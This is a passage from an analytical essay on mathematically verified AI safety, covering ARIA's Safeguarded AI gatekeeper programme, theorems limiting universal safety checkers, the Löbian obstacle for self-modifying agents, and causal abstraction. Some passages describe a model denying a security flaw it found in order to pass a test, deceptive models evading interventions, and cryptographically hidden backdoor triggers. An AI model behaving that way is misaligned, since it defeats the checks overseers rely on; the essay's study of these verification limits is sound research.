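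Tegmark and Omohundro themselves suggest setting aside requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and starting with easier ones, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, or that a protocol keeps private messages private. Dalrymple and colleagues add AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

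The synthesiser shows why narrow guarantees are easier. Laboratories send such a machine a genetic sequence and it builds the DNA. If L is a list of forbidden sequences, the specification is

*for every order x, if x contains a sequence on L, the machine makes nothing.*

This φ refers only to orders and products. The proof does not need a model of the human body because biologists have used their knowledge of disease to compile L. The proof would not cover a pathogen missing from L, or a customer who orders harmless-looking fragments and joins them elsewhere. It also depends on the machine behaving as its description assumes, so Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering.

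Rules for software are even easier to specify, because software is already symbolic. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, AI agents helped prove several cryptographic guarantees of the Signal messaging protocol in a four-week project. When given older versions of the protocol, the agents found flaws that Signal had since fixed. The proofs covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app.

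### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Critics of both proposals object that a proof is about symbols, and that most of the danger comes from differences between those symbols and the world. Their main example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that programming errors would not make the lander's software fail. Their proof did not cover the physical process of landing or the effects of a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would leave most of it in place.

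The critics also argue that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, a verifier would need something like a simulation of the virus inside a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be harder to model, because a developer cannot know who will read a chatbot's answer, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

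Even a perfect set of laws would need data about the starting conditions. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that the laws of physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from observation and to treat the remaining uncertainty conservatively.

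An older version of the objection is less convincing. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that a safety proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". But current physics is extremely accurate under the conditions in which computers and people operate, and a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Missing data about cells and brains is a much bigger obstacle than undiscovered physical laws.

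According to a published reply to the critics, some of their complaints about Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest claims are reasonable, but they don't carry over to Guaranteed Safe AI, because checking a DNA order for particular sequences does not involve simulating a body. The reply is right about the DNA synthesiser, though Tegmark and Omohundro do make the broader claim elsewhere, in a scenario where AI systems that design molecules must prove each design safe for humans. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also gives the examples of a medical diagnosis system, whose world model is a model of the human body, and household robots that must ensure no harm comes to people, and the objections apply fully to both.

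Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing from the AI systems that people fear most, which are ones that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If such planning is possible, they argue, then accurate enough world models must be possible too. This is a serious point, but a verifier has to account for every action the system might take, whereas a planner can choose a route through the parts of the world it understands and ignore the rest. The planner's knowledge may also sit in a network that nobody can read, while the framework requires a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate and readable model of human behaviour may be out of reach.

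They add that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to build one, although stating beliefs explicitly does not make them true. The premise that no adequate world model exists therefore holds for general-purpose systems but not for many machines with a limited job.

### What became of the British programme

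The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a process that checks the AI's outputs against a specification. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on such guarantees. One aimed to coordinate the electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid.

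The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled its plan to train specialised AI systems for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the training went instead to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

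ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to rapid progress, which had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers little protection against a model that anyone can run without it. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, took over as director. In the programme's revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents produce verified software and hardware.

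The programme's results so far are mostly groundwork, and ARIA was still building and testing the toolkit in mid-2026. The team ARIA highlighted, which studies pharmaceutical supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled their processes mathematically and identified promising uses for AI. A further call for proposals opened on 4 September 2026, with decisions due on 30 November. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate partner will attack each system. The programme ends in late 2027.

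These changes move the programme towards problems where people can write φ with confidence. Ammann still hopes to extend it to energy, transport and medical devices later. She also lists unsolved problems that the critics had raised, including how a regulator can know that a proof applies to the machine it is inspecting.

### Whether alignment has a stable target

A perfect world model would predict outcomes but would not establish which of them are good. Großmann argues that human values do not provide a single, fixed answer. Somebody must decide whose values count and find out what those people want, and the answer may change in the meantime.

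Even small cases involve contested choices. To remove bias from a language system, researchers deleted its association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which associations are stereotypes and which are part of a word's meaning.

A specification that combines several people's wishes can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose three people rank three options. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The rule "never choose an option if a majority prefers another" is precise and sounds fair, but every choice violates it. Großmann cites work by Eckersley that uses impossibility results of this kind to argue that no single objective can meet every reasonable demand.

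People who disagree about values could still agree on a specification, because people often accept a procedure when they cannot agree on a result. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. That may still be progress, since many societies have settled on elections and juries. ARIA's programme includes research on how affected groups could deliberate and bargain over acceptable risk. A fair process would give a specification legitimacy, but the resulting principles would probably be in ordinary language, and somebody would still have to turn a sentence like "respect people's privacy" into mathematics.

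Changes in people's values are manageable if the system doesn't cause them. Engineers certify a building against the code in force that year, and they could certify an AI system against a dated specification and recertify it when the specification changes. Großmann describes a harder case, called performative target shift, in which the system alters the values that people later use to judge it. If φ requires that users approve of the outcome, a system can satisfy φ by improving the outcome or by changing what users approve of. To exclude the latter, the specification would have to distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation, and the world model would have to predict both.

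Narrow targets avoid most of this problem. Großmann accepts that a developer can specify a list of approved actions and keep an agent to it. But harm can come from a combination of permitted steps. He cites a study by Glukhov and colleagues in which individually safe answers revealed harmful information when combined. A longer list of rules can deal with the combinations people have thought of.

Research on what to align a model to has lagged behind research on alignment methods. The ARC researcher, speaking for himself and not for ARC, wrote that ARC had recently spent very little time on what to align a model to, and he considered this the most neglected part of its agenda. In the proposal he finds most plausible, an AI would act on a user's present preferences and leave hard questions to the judgement of the user's future self. The AI would have to improve the world by that later judgement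 without influencing it. He regards distinguishing improvement from influence as a technical problem, and expects that ARC will not be able to test any solution for years.

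## Theorems against a universal safety checker, and against a system certifying its successors

Even with a correct specification, people would still have to check systems against it. The most convenient tool would be a universal verifier, which could report correctly, for every program, whether it is safe, but a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953 rules this out. The theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program, which is usually what a developer wants. Several recent papers nevertheless argue from it, or from related results, that nobody can ever verify alignment.

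### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and in finite time, whether the program has it.

The theorem follows from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this question in every case. Suppose a program D could. Somebody could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. G then runs for ever if D predicts that the program would stop, and stops if D predicts that it would run for ever. When G receives its own text, D's prediction is wrong either way, because G does the opposite of what D predicts G will do.

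A program is "safe" here if it never performs some forbidden action, such as deleting a backup. For any program M, a programmer can write a new program that simulates M and then, if M stops, deletes the backup. The new program is safe exactly when M runs for ever, so a universal safety checker would solve the halting problem. The proof for other semantic properties is almost the same. Instead of deleting the backup, the new program runs a program that has the property if a program that does nothing lacks it, or lacks the property if a program that does nothing has it.

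In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program only a few lines long that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is safe only if the conjecture is true. The conjecture remains unproved, although nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18. A universal safety checker would settle it, along with many other open problems in mathematics.

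By the theorem, every checker fails on some program, but that program can differ from one checker to another. Many programs are easy to prove safe. For example, a program with no instruction for deleting anything cannot delete the backup. De Gouw and his colleagues could prove that their repaired TimSort never crashes the way the original did, despite Rice's theorem, because they were studying one routine.

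A checker can also avoid the theorem by rejecting any program it cannot decide. The Linux verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the operating system's core, admits only programs it can prove safe. It is sound but not complete, so it rejects some safe programs.

Any particular proof system misses some safe programs. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent formal system includes basic arithmetic and has a mechanical test for what counts as a proof, there are statements it can neither prove nor refute, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Pérez-Acle applies the same idea to safety by constructing a program that searches all the proofs in a system F for a proof that the program is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If F proves only true statements, no such proof can exist, because the program would find it and perform the forbidden action.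 The program therefore searches forever and is safe, but F cannot prove that it is.

This argument proves that the program is safe, provided that F proves only true statements. A slightly stronger system, F plus the assumption that F is consistent, can also prove the program safe. But the stronger system fails to prove the safety of other safe programs, so no single system can prove all safe programs safe. These programs can be short. Pérez-Acle built them for four simple checkers, and each consisted of the checker's code plus fewer than 950 characters.

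The same preprint examines which rules a gatekeeper could enforce on programs written by an AI assistant if every decision needed evidence that a machine can check. For the rule "never perform the forbidden action", evidence can confirm every violation, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the violation happens, but it cannot confirm every case of compliance. If the rule is that a program must publish the same output whatever value a secret has, or that it must eventually answer every request, evidence can confirm neither every case of compliance nor every violation. In general, evidence can confirm every program in a class defined by visible behaviour only if a finite record of that behaviour is enough to put a program in the class.

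Many safe programs can be proven safe, and the theorem does not support the abstract's claim that "no safe program can be cleared for good". Pérez-Acle ran every valid program of one to four instructions in a simple language, 483,641 in all, and methods that never give a wrong answer determined whether 98.2% of them were safe.

### Systems with finite memory

Rice's theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory. A deployed language model has fixed weights, limited numerical precision and a maximum text length, so a checker could in principle try every text. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to such a model. The theorem applies more directly to the code the model writes, because an AI agent can use ordinary programming languages, which can express any computation.

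The computer that runs the code is also finite, which makes the code's safety decidable. As Pérez-Acle explains, a program that uses m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states. If it runs for 2^m steps without misbehaving, it must have returned to an earlier state, and because each state determines the next, it will repeat the same cycle forever. A checker can therefore determine whether the program is safe by running it for 2^m steps. For 64 bits, enough to store eight letters, that would take about 585 years at a billion steps a second.

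A checker that is always right about whether a program misbehaves within its first T steps must, on some programs, take about as long as running the program for T steps. For any such checker, somebody can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finished well before T steps, its prediction would be wrong. This limit does not apply to a checker that may answer "unknown".

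Programs written to defeat a checker are unusual. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million programs at random, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the experiment, an eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2% and a 32-step test passed only 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. The experiment shows that a problem that is impossible in the worst case can be easy in nearly all others, but random programs are a poor guide to trained networks or to code from an agent trying to evade a check.

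Melo and colleagues argued in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 that alignment is decidable for AI systems built to halt, but halting alone is not enough. For any program M, consider a program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, misbehaves if M has halted by then, and otherwise returns 0. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on all inputs only if M never halts. A safety checker for all programs that always halt would therefore solve the halting problem. The systems that Melo and colleagues consider also have fixed-length inputs, so there are only finitely many cases to check. A language model with a maximum text length also has finitely many possible inputs, but far too many to check one by one.

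Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finiteness only moves the difficulty. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the statements of first-order logic, the standard language of mathematical proof, that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with stated relations between them, and it can describe a computer's entire run, including which symbol occupies each memory cell at each moment. The theorem's proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a statement that describes a run of M from start to halt, and some finite structure fits the statement exactly when M halts.

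Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can verify safety for one fixed hardware configuration but not for all finite configurations at once. He adds that a self-modifying AI needs the broader guarantee, because nobody knows which configuration it will produce next. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a general procedure. No procedure can recognise every statement true in all finite structures, but people can still prove particular ones. Programmers have written many proofs that cover infinitely many finite cases, such as proofs that a sorting routine works on lists of any length.

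### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal's preprint, first posted in March 2026 and revised in May, presents the limits of verification as a trilemma in which a verifier can have any two of soundness, generality and tractability, but never all three. Agarwal calls a verifier *general* if it is complete over the full range of inputs. A verifier is *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

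Agarwal proves a lemma for each pair:

- A sound and general verifier is not tractable, because verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for transformers with unlimited resources.
- A sound and tractable verifier is not general, because networks that compute the same function may differ in alignment, and the verifier has to treat them alike.
- A general and tractable verifier is not sound, because it can examine only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned network may behave well on all of them.

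Each of the three lemmas implies that no verifier has all three qualities at once, so proving one lemma is enough. The tractability lemma follows from the known hardness of verifying ReLU networks, under the usual assumption that NP-complete problems are intractable. The other two lemmas depend on doubtful premises, but if correct, they add obstacles that would remain even if networks turned out to be easy to verify.

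The lemma about networks with the same function begins with the fact that the 512 hidden units of a layer can be numbered in about 10^1166 ways without changing any output. Agarwal then assumes that some networks with identical outputs on every input differ in alignment. This contradicts the lemma about tractability, which treats alignment as a semantic property, meaning one that depends only on the network's input-output behavior. Networks with identical outputs cannot differ in a semantic property, and Rice's theorem does not cover properties that are not semantic.

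The evidence for such pairs comes from networks that agree on some inputs but not all. In one experiment, researchers trained agents to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. The agents learned to run to the end instead of looking for the coin. In training they behaved just like agents that sought the coin, but not once the coin was elsewhere. The two kinds of agent therefore computed different functions, and a semantic definition of alignment can distinguish them.

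A better reason to care about internal differences is that two networks with identical outputs today might respond differently to further training. But even if alignment does depend on internal structure, the lemma fails. Agarwal argues that a sound verifier must give both networks the same verdict because a certificate is about what a system computes. But her definition of soundness rules out only certifying a misaligned system, so a sound verifier that reads the weights could certify one network and reject the other.

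The lemma about testing applies only to verifiers that learn about a network by trying inputs. Agarwal illustrates it with a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. One with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when x is between those two values. A tester who never tries a number in that range cannot tell them apart. A verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05, although the May version claims that no amount of computing power would help.

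Interval and linear bounds use the weights in the same way, and were used to prove facts about infinitely many inputs to the two-unit network without trying any of them. The ambiguity of behaviour is therefore a serious limit for outside auditors who can only send questions to a model, but not for a developer who has the weights. The developer can easily read billions of weights but has difficulty judging what they imply for alignment, and many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Agarwal acknowledges this in her proposed way past the obstacle, an interpretability method whose description of a network ignores the numbering of the units but changes whenever alignment does.

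### Claims that safe systems are too rare to find

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws the much stronger conclusion that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. This paper is a preprint, as are those by Pérez-Acle, Agarwal and Gumbau Mezquita, while the paper by Melo and colleagues appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

Yao begins with an informal paradox. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list every rule of good behaviour, but they would need examples of every rule to teach them all, and they would need the list to produce those examples. The paradox assumes that a system learns only the cases it has seen. Learning is useful because systems also handle many unseen cases, although nothing guarantees that they handle all of them correctly.

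Yao proves that checking whether a policy (a rule that gives an output for every input) is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. This result is the complement of the known one about finding counterexamples and has a similar proof. It is sound as a statement about the worst case.

According to another theorem, the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, so weights chosen at random would be safe with probability zero. The proof sketch relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe settings being infinitely thin, and on a small change being able to move a network across it. But a region with a thin boundary can still be large. For example, suppose the two-unit network's output is multiplied by a weight w, so that y = w(h1 + h2), and w is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 2. The largest possible output is w, so the property y ≤ 1 holds whenever w is at most 1, which is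 half the time. If w is 0.5, the property still holds after small changes to w.

Yao's own experiment also conflicts with the theorem. He sampled 50,000 simple policies and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a probability of harm below the chosen threshold of 1%. If safe policies had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none. Safe policies were rare in that experiment, but training searches for good weights instead of drawing them at random, so rarity alone doesn't show that training cannot find them.

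Yao defends worst-case analysis because a capable AI seeks out the unusual situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand a guarantee for every input, but not to expect a particular network to be among the hardest to verify. The hardness theorem is about the worst network, and an adversary who picks only the inputs doesn't choose the network. An adversary who builds the network, however, could make it hard to verify. Yao describes a hidden trigger protected by cryptography, which a verifier could find only by breaking the cipher. Anyone who receives a model from an untrusted source should take that possibility seriously.

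Apostol Vassilev argued in 2026 that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt.

### Löb's theorem and the trustworthiness of successors

A proof about an AI system may no longer apply if the system can rewrite itself or build a successor. Someone then has to verify the new version, and a system more capable than its developers may have to do this itself. A theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits how far the system can rely on the new version's reasoning.

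Let F be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □A stand for "F proves A". Löb's theorem states:

*if F proves □A → A, then F proves A.*

The formula □A → A means "if F proves A, then A is true". A person who trusts F would accept this formula for every statement A, but by the theorem, F can prove it only when F can prove A itself. When A is the false statement 1 = 2, the formula is equivalent to the claim that F is consistent, so Gödel's result that F cannot prove its own consistency is a special case.

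The proof assumes that F proves □A → A. It uses a sentence L that F proves equivalent to "if F proves L, then A". Gödel's methods guarantee that L exists.

1. If F proves L, then F proves "if F proves L, then A". F can also verify that its proof of L is a proof, so it proves "F proves L". Combining the two, it proves A. F can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □L → □A.
2. Together with the assumption, this gives F a proof of □L → A.
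3. That formula is equivalent to L, so F proves L.
4. F can verify that proof, so it proves □L, and from step 2 it obtains A.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, applied the theorem to an agent that takes an action only when F proves that the action is safe. This agent considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system F. From the successor's design, the agent can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then F proves that b is safe. It now needs to conclude that b is safe, which requires

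□(b is safe) → b is safe

for every action b that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, F can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. If F proved it for every possible action, F would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

The agent could still approve a successor by proving in advance that each of the successor's possible actions is safe. But people build a more capable successor so that it can find good actions that the agent did not foresee. The agent cannot approve those actions merely because the successor reasons the same way, and this difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle does not mean that the successor is dangerous, since a person who believes that F proves only true statements can see that the successor's actions are as safe as the agent's.

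### Proposed ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give the agent a stronger system than its successor uses. If the agent uses F plus the axiom "whatever F proves is true", it can approve a successor that uses F. That successor can approve only agents that use a system weaker than F. An agent with 100 extra levels of axioms can therefore start a chain of about 100 successors, but each has less mathematical strength than the one before, while self-improvement is supposed to make each successor stronger.

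Schemes that let trust continue indefinitely may bring a different failure, in which an agent is unreliable because it trusts its successors too easily. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. For example, an agent that must eventually press a button could reason that its successor will make sure somebody presses it, so it need not do so now. If every later agent reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button.

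Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. If the probabilities are treated as market prices, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper derives a form of self-trust from this condition: the procedure comes to rely on its own later probabilities, and it assigns increasingly high probability to the consistency of its underlying formal system. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because assigning a statement high probability doesn't prove it. But the procedure could not certify a particular change to a particular system, because it is far too slow for practical use and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is.

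Other researchers have used Löb's theorem to create trust between agents. Bárász and colleagues showed in 2014 how two programs that can read each other's code could cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate". If F proves C, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so C is true. This reasoning can be carried out in F, so F proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, F proves C, and both programs cooperate. Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs that search only for proofs up to a limited length. Trust here rests on one statement about two known programs, so neither needs the general principle that whatever F proves is true. Abram Demski has more recently studied trust in the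 harder case, in which an agent has to endorse the decisions of a successor it cannot predict.

### Whether safety can survive unlimited change

Gumbau Mezquita claims that the difficulty goes beyond agents that reason in a formal system. He represents self-modification by a rule, Φ, that turns each version of a program into the next. Under certain conditions on Φ, he uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for any given version, whether it and the next version are both safe or both unsafe. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he regards as no longer general.

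The theorem does not support that conclusion. It concerns arbitrary versions, whose present safety is unknown, while the conclusion is about a version that people have already verified. In one of the paper's examples, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and Φ turns each program into one that can answer only the input 0. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe therefore knows that the next one is not.

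In an equally simple counterexample, the program always stays safe. Call a program safe if it answers the input 0 with any number except 7, and let Φ add 1 to each of the program's answers. This rule satisfies the conditions of the theorem, because a program that answers 6 becomes unsafe and a program that never answers stays unsafe. If a program starts by answering 8, applying Φ repeatedly makes it answer 9, 10, 11 and so on. Its behaviour changes at every step, but a one-line proof shows that it never becomes unsafe.

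Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI supervise another cannot solve the problem. In his view, a supervisor that can audit a general AI must be equally general, so it needs its own supervisor, and the chain never ends. That would follow if the supervisor had to predict everything the other system might do, but it can instead require a proof, and checking a proof takes very little intelligence.

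### Accepting changes only with a proof

Rice's theorem does not prevent developers from designing a system so that they can prove things about it, or from refusing any change that arrives without a proof. The idea goes back to proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety rule, and the recipient verifies the proof with a small checker before running the program.

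A system that modifies itself must be unable to alter the checker or the specification φ. The current version keeps running until the checker accepts a proof that the new version satisfies φ. If the first version satisfies φ and every accepted proof is valid, then every later version satisfies φ. This does not require assuming that the new version reasons correctly, because the checker examines a proof about its behaviour. People still have to trust the formal system, but they can do so from outside it.

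Some designs need only one proof. If a small piece of code in a car enforces the rule about stopping distance, and the neural network driving the car cannot alter or bypass that code, then a proof about the code and the brakes covers every network that engineers might later install. On a larger scale, Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned. Nobody yet has such operations for general-purpose systems.

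These designs all reject some safe changes, because a checker that requires proofs will reject any safe program whose proof nobody has found. Pérez-Acle measured this effect for a very crude rule, which admits a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9% of all safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated checker would admit more, but Pérez-Acle proves that any sound checker of this kind omits infinitely many safe programs.

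Proofs also take time. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system must either wait for the checker after each modification or run uncertified for a while. Waiting may put a developer behind competitors who don't wait. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a practical system inspired by it that Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, drops the proof requirement and tests each new version on programming tasks instead.

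The difficulty is even greater for large trained models. A round of training can alter billions of weights, so a proof about the old weights may not apply to the new ones. A developer who accepted only proven changes could not install a retrained language model until somebody had proved that it satisfied φ. If φ concerns the model's own behaviour and depends on its weights, nobody has yet produced that kind of proof for a large network.

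## What a causal model of a whole network would have to be

One way to prove that a large network has some property would be to find a much smaller description of what the network does, show that the description is accurate, and prove the property for the description. On one influential view, the description has to be a causal model, which specifies the network's internal quantities and what would happen if someone changed them.

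### What a proof would gain from a causal model

In the two-unit network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2, the hidden units together record a single quantity, the difference between the inputs, and the output is the size of that difference. If D now stands for the difference and not for the domain, the whole network reduces to

D = x1 − x2

y = |D|

Interval bounds give only y ≤ 2 on the network itself, but on the small model they prove y ≤ 1 without splitting the problem into cases. Inputs between 0 and 1 put D between −1 and 1, so |D| lies between 0 and 1. In a larger network, an explanation that merged hundreds of units into a few quantities could save far more work. But somebody would still have to prove that the small model matches the network, and that proof might take as much work as the explanation saved.

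Proving a rule about a network's outputs does not logically require a causal model of the network. Tools such as α,β-CROWN prove such rules for networks whose workings nobody can explain. A causal model can at most make the proof short enough to find.

Rules about a system's reasons are different, because whether a model follows them depends on what produced its answer inside the network. Suppose a developer tests a model by asking whether the code it has just written contains a security flaw, and the model wrongly answers "no". It may have missed the flaw, or it may have found the flaw and denied it because the test rewards that answer. The input and the output are the same either way. A rule against all false answers would cover both cases, but only an infallible model could satisfy it. People want to forbid giving false answers in order to pass a test.

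A causal model could express such a rule. Let G be an internal variable that represents the answer the test is expected to reward. The rule might then be:

*for every input x in the domain and every value g, setting G to g leaves the answer to x unchanged.*

Two networks with identical outputs could differ in whether they satisfy this property, so it is not a semantic property. Checking it is also only as reliable as the identification of G. If the network holds a second copy of the same information elsewhere, changing G may have no effect on the answer, and a deceptive model would pass. Ruling that out requires accounting for the rest of the network too.

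### Variables, rules and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its rule with a constant, and leaves all the other rules unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses these definitions to describe many methods for studying the inside of networks in the same terms.

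On the inputs 0.9 and 0.2, the two-unit network has h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0. If a researcher sets h2 to 0.3, h1 stays at 0.7 and y rises to 1. No input could have produced those values of h1 and h2 together. Researchers can therefore learn things about a network by intervening on it that they could not learn by only observing it run.

They also distinguish information that a network uses from information that is merely present. Researchers can often train a simple program, called a probe, to read a fact off a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Geiger and colleagues note that a successful probe does not guarantee that the fact plays any part in producing the output. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and observing the output.

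A neural network is already a structural causal model. Its variables are the inputs and the units, and its rules are the weighted sums and activation functions. This model is exact and complete, so in one sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts", in the words of Geiger and colleagues. Scientists have applied the same kind of analysis to weather and human brains, where they cannot measure or control most of the variables. In a neural network they can measure any activation perfectly and set it to any value. But this causal model has as many variables as the network has units, so a proof that relies on it is no easier than a proof about the network.

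The opposite extreme is a model with a single variable, the output, whose rule is "run the network on the input". This model is also exact, but it explains nothing about how the network computes the output. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that every network has a trivial causal model of this kind.

Exactness is therefore easy at either extreme. It is difficult to find a model in between that is still faithful to the network but has few enough variables and simple enough rules to be useful in a proof. A person need not be able to read the model, as long as a program searching for proofs can use it.

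### When a smaller model is faithful

*Causal abstraction* defines "faithful" precisely. It starts from an *alignment*, which matches each variable of the small model with a group of the network's variables and specifies how to translate the group's values into that variable's value. For the two-unit network, the alignment matches D with the pair h1 and h2, and the translation is D = h1 − h2. An alignment may leave out some of the network's variables. The groups cannot overlap, which is a problem because networks often spread one concept over many units and use each unit for several concepts. Researchers can get round this by rewriting a layer's activations in new coordinates before aligning them, much as one can describe a point on a map with axes that run north-east and north-west.

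The small model is an abstraction of the network if two procedures give the same result for every intervention that the alignment covers:

1. Intervene on the network, let it run, and translate its final state into the small model's variables.
2. Translate the intervention, carry it out on the small model, and let that run.

In symbols, let N be the network, S the small model and i an intervention on N. If τ translates states and ω translates interventions, the condition is

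τ(N after i) = S after ω(i).

Choosing an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so an abstraction has to agree with the network on every input the alignment covers. It also has to agree under interventions on the variables between input and output, and a model that is right on every input can still be wrong about those interventions.

Geiger and colleagues use the network whose output m is the larger of its two inputs. In their version a third hidden unit computes h3 = x1 + x2, so that m = (h1 + h2 + h3)/2. They simplify it in three steps, and prove that steps of these three types are enough to build any alignment:

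1. They drop h3, since the output can use x1 + x2 directly.
2. They merge h1 and h2 into one variable.
3. They merge that variable's values, so that it records only whether x1 is at least as large as x2.

The resulting small model outputs x1 if the recorded statement is true and x2 if it is false. Its output is correct for every pair of inputs, and the paper describes the model as an abstraction of the network.

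However, the small model does not meet the condition for every intervention. Suppose the network runs on 0.2 and 0.4, but h1 and h2 are set to 0.7 and 0, the values they would have on 0.9 and 0.2. The network's output is then (0.7 + 0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65. In the small model, the same intervention makes the statement "x1 is at least as large as x2" true, so the output is x1, or 0.2. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference between x1 and x2, while the small model keeps only its sign.

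### Swapping activations between inputs

The test just described is an *interchange intervention*. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but sets some of its variables to the values they take on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the small model and compares the two outputs. The proportion of swaps on which the outputs agree is a common measure of how faithful the small model is.

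The model y = |D| passes this test whenever the researcher swaps h1 and h2 together. If the base inputs are 0.9 and 0.2 and the source inputs are 0.1 and 0.4, h1 and h2 become 0 and 0.3, and the network outputs 0.3. In the small model, D becomes −0.3, so |D| is also 0.3.

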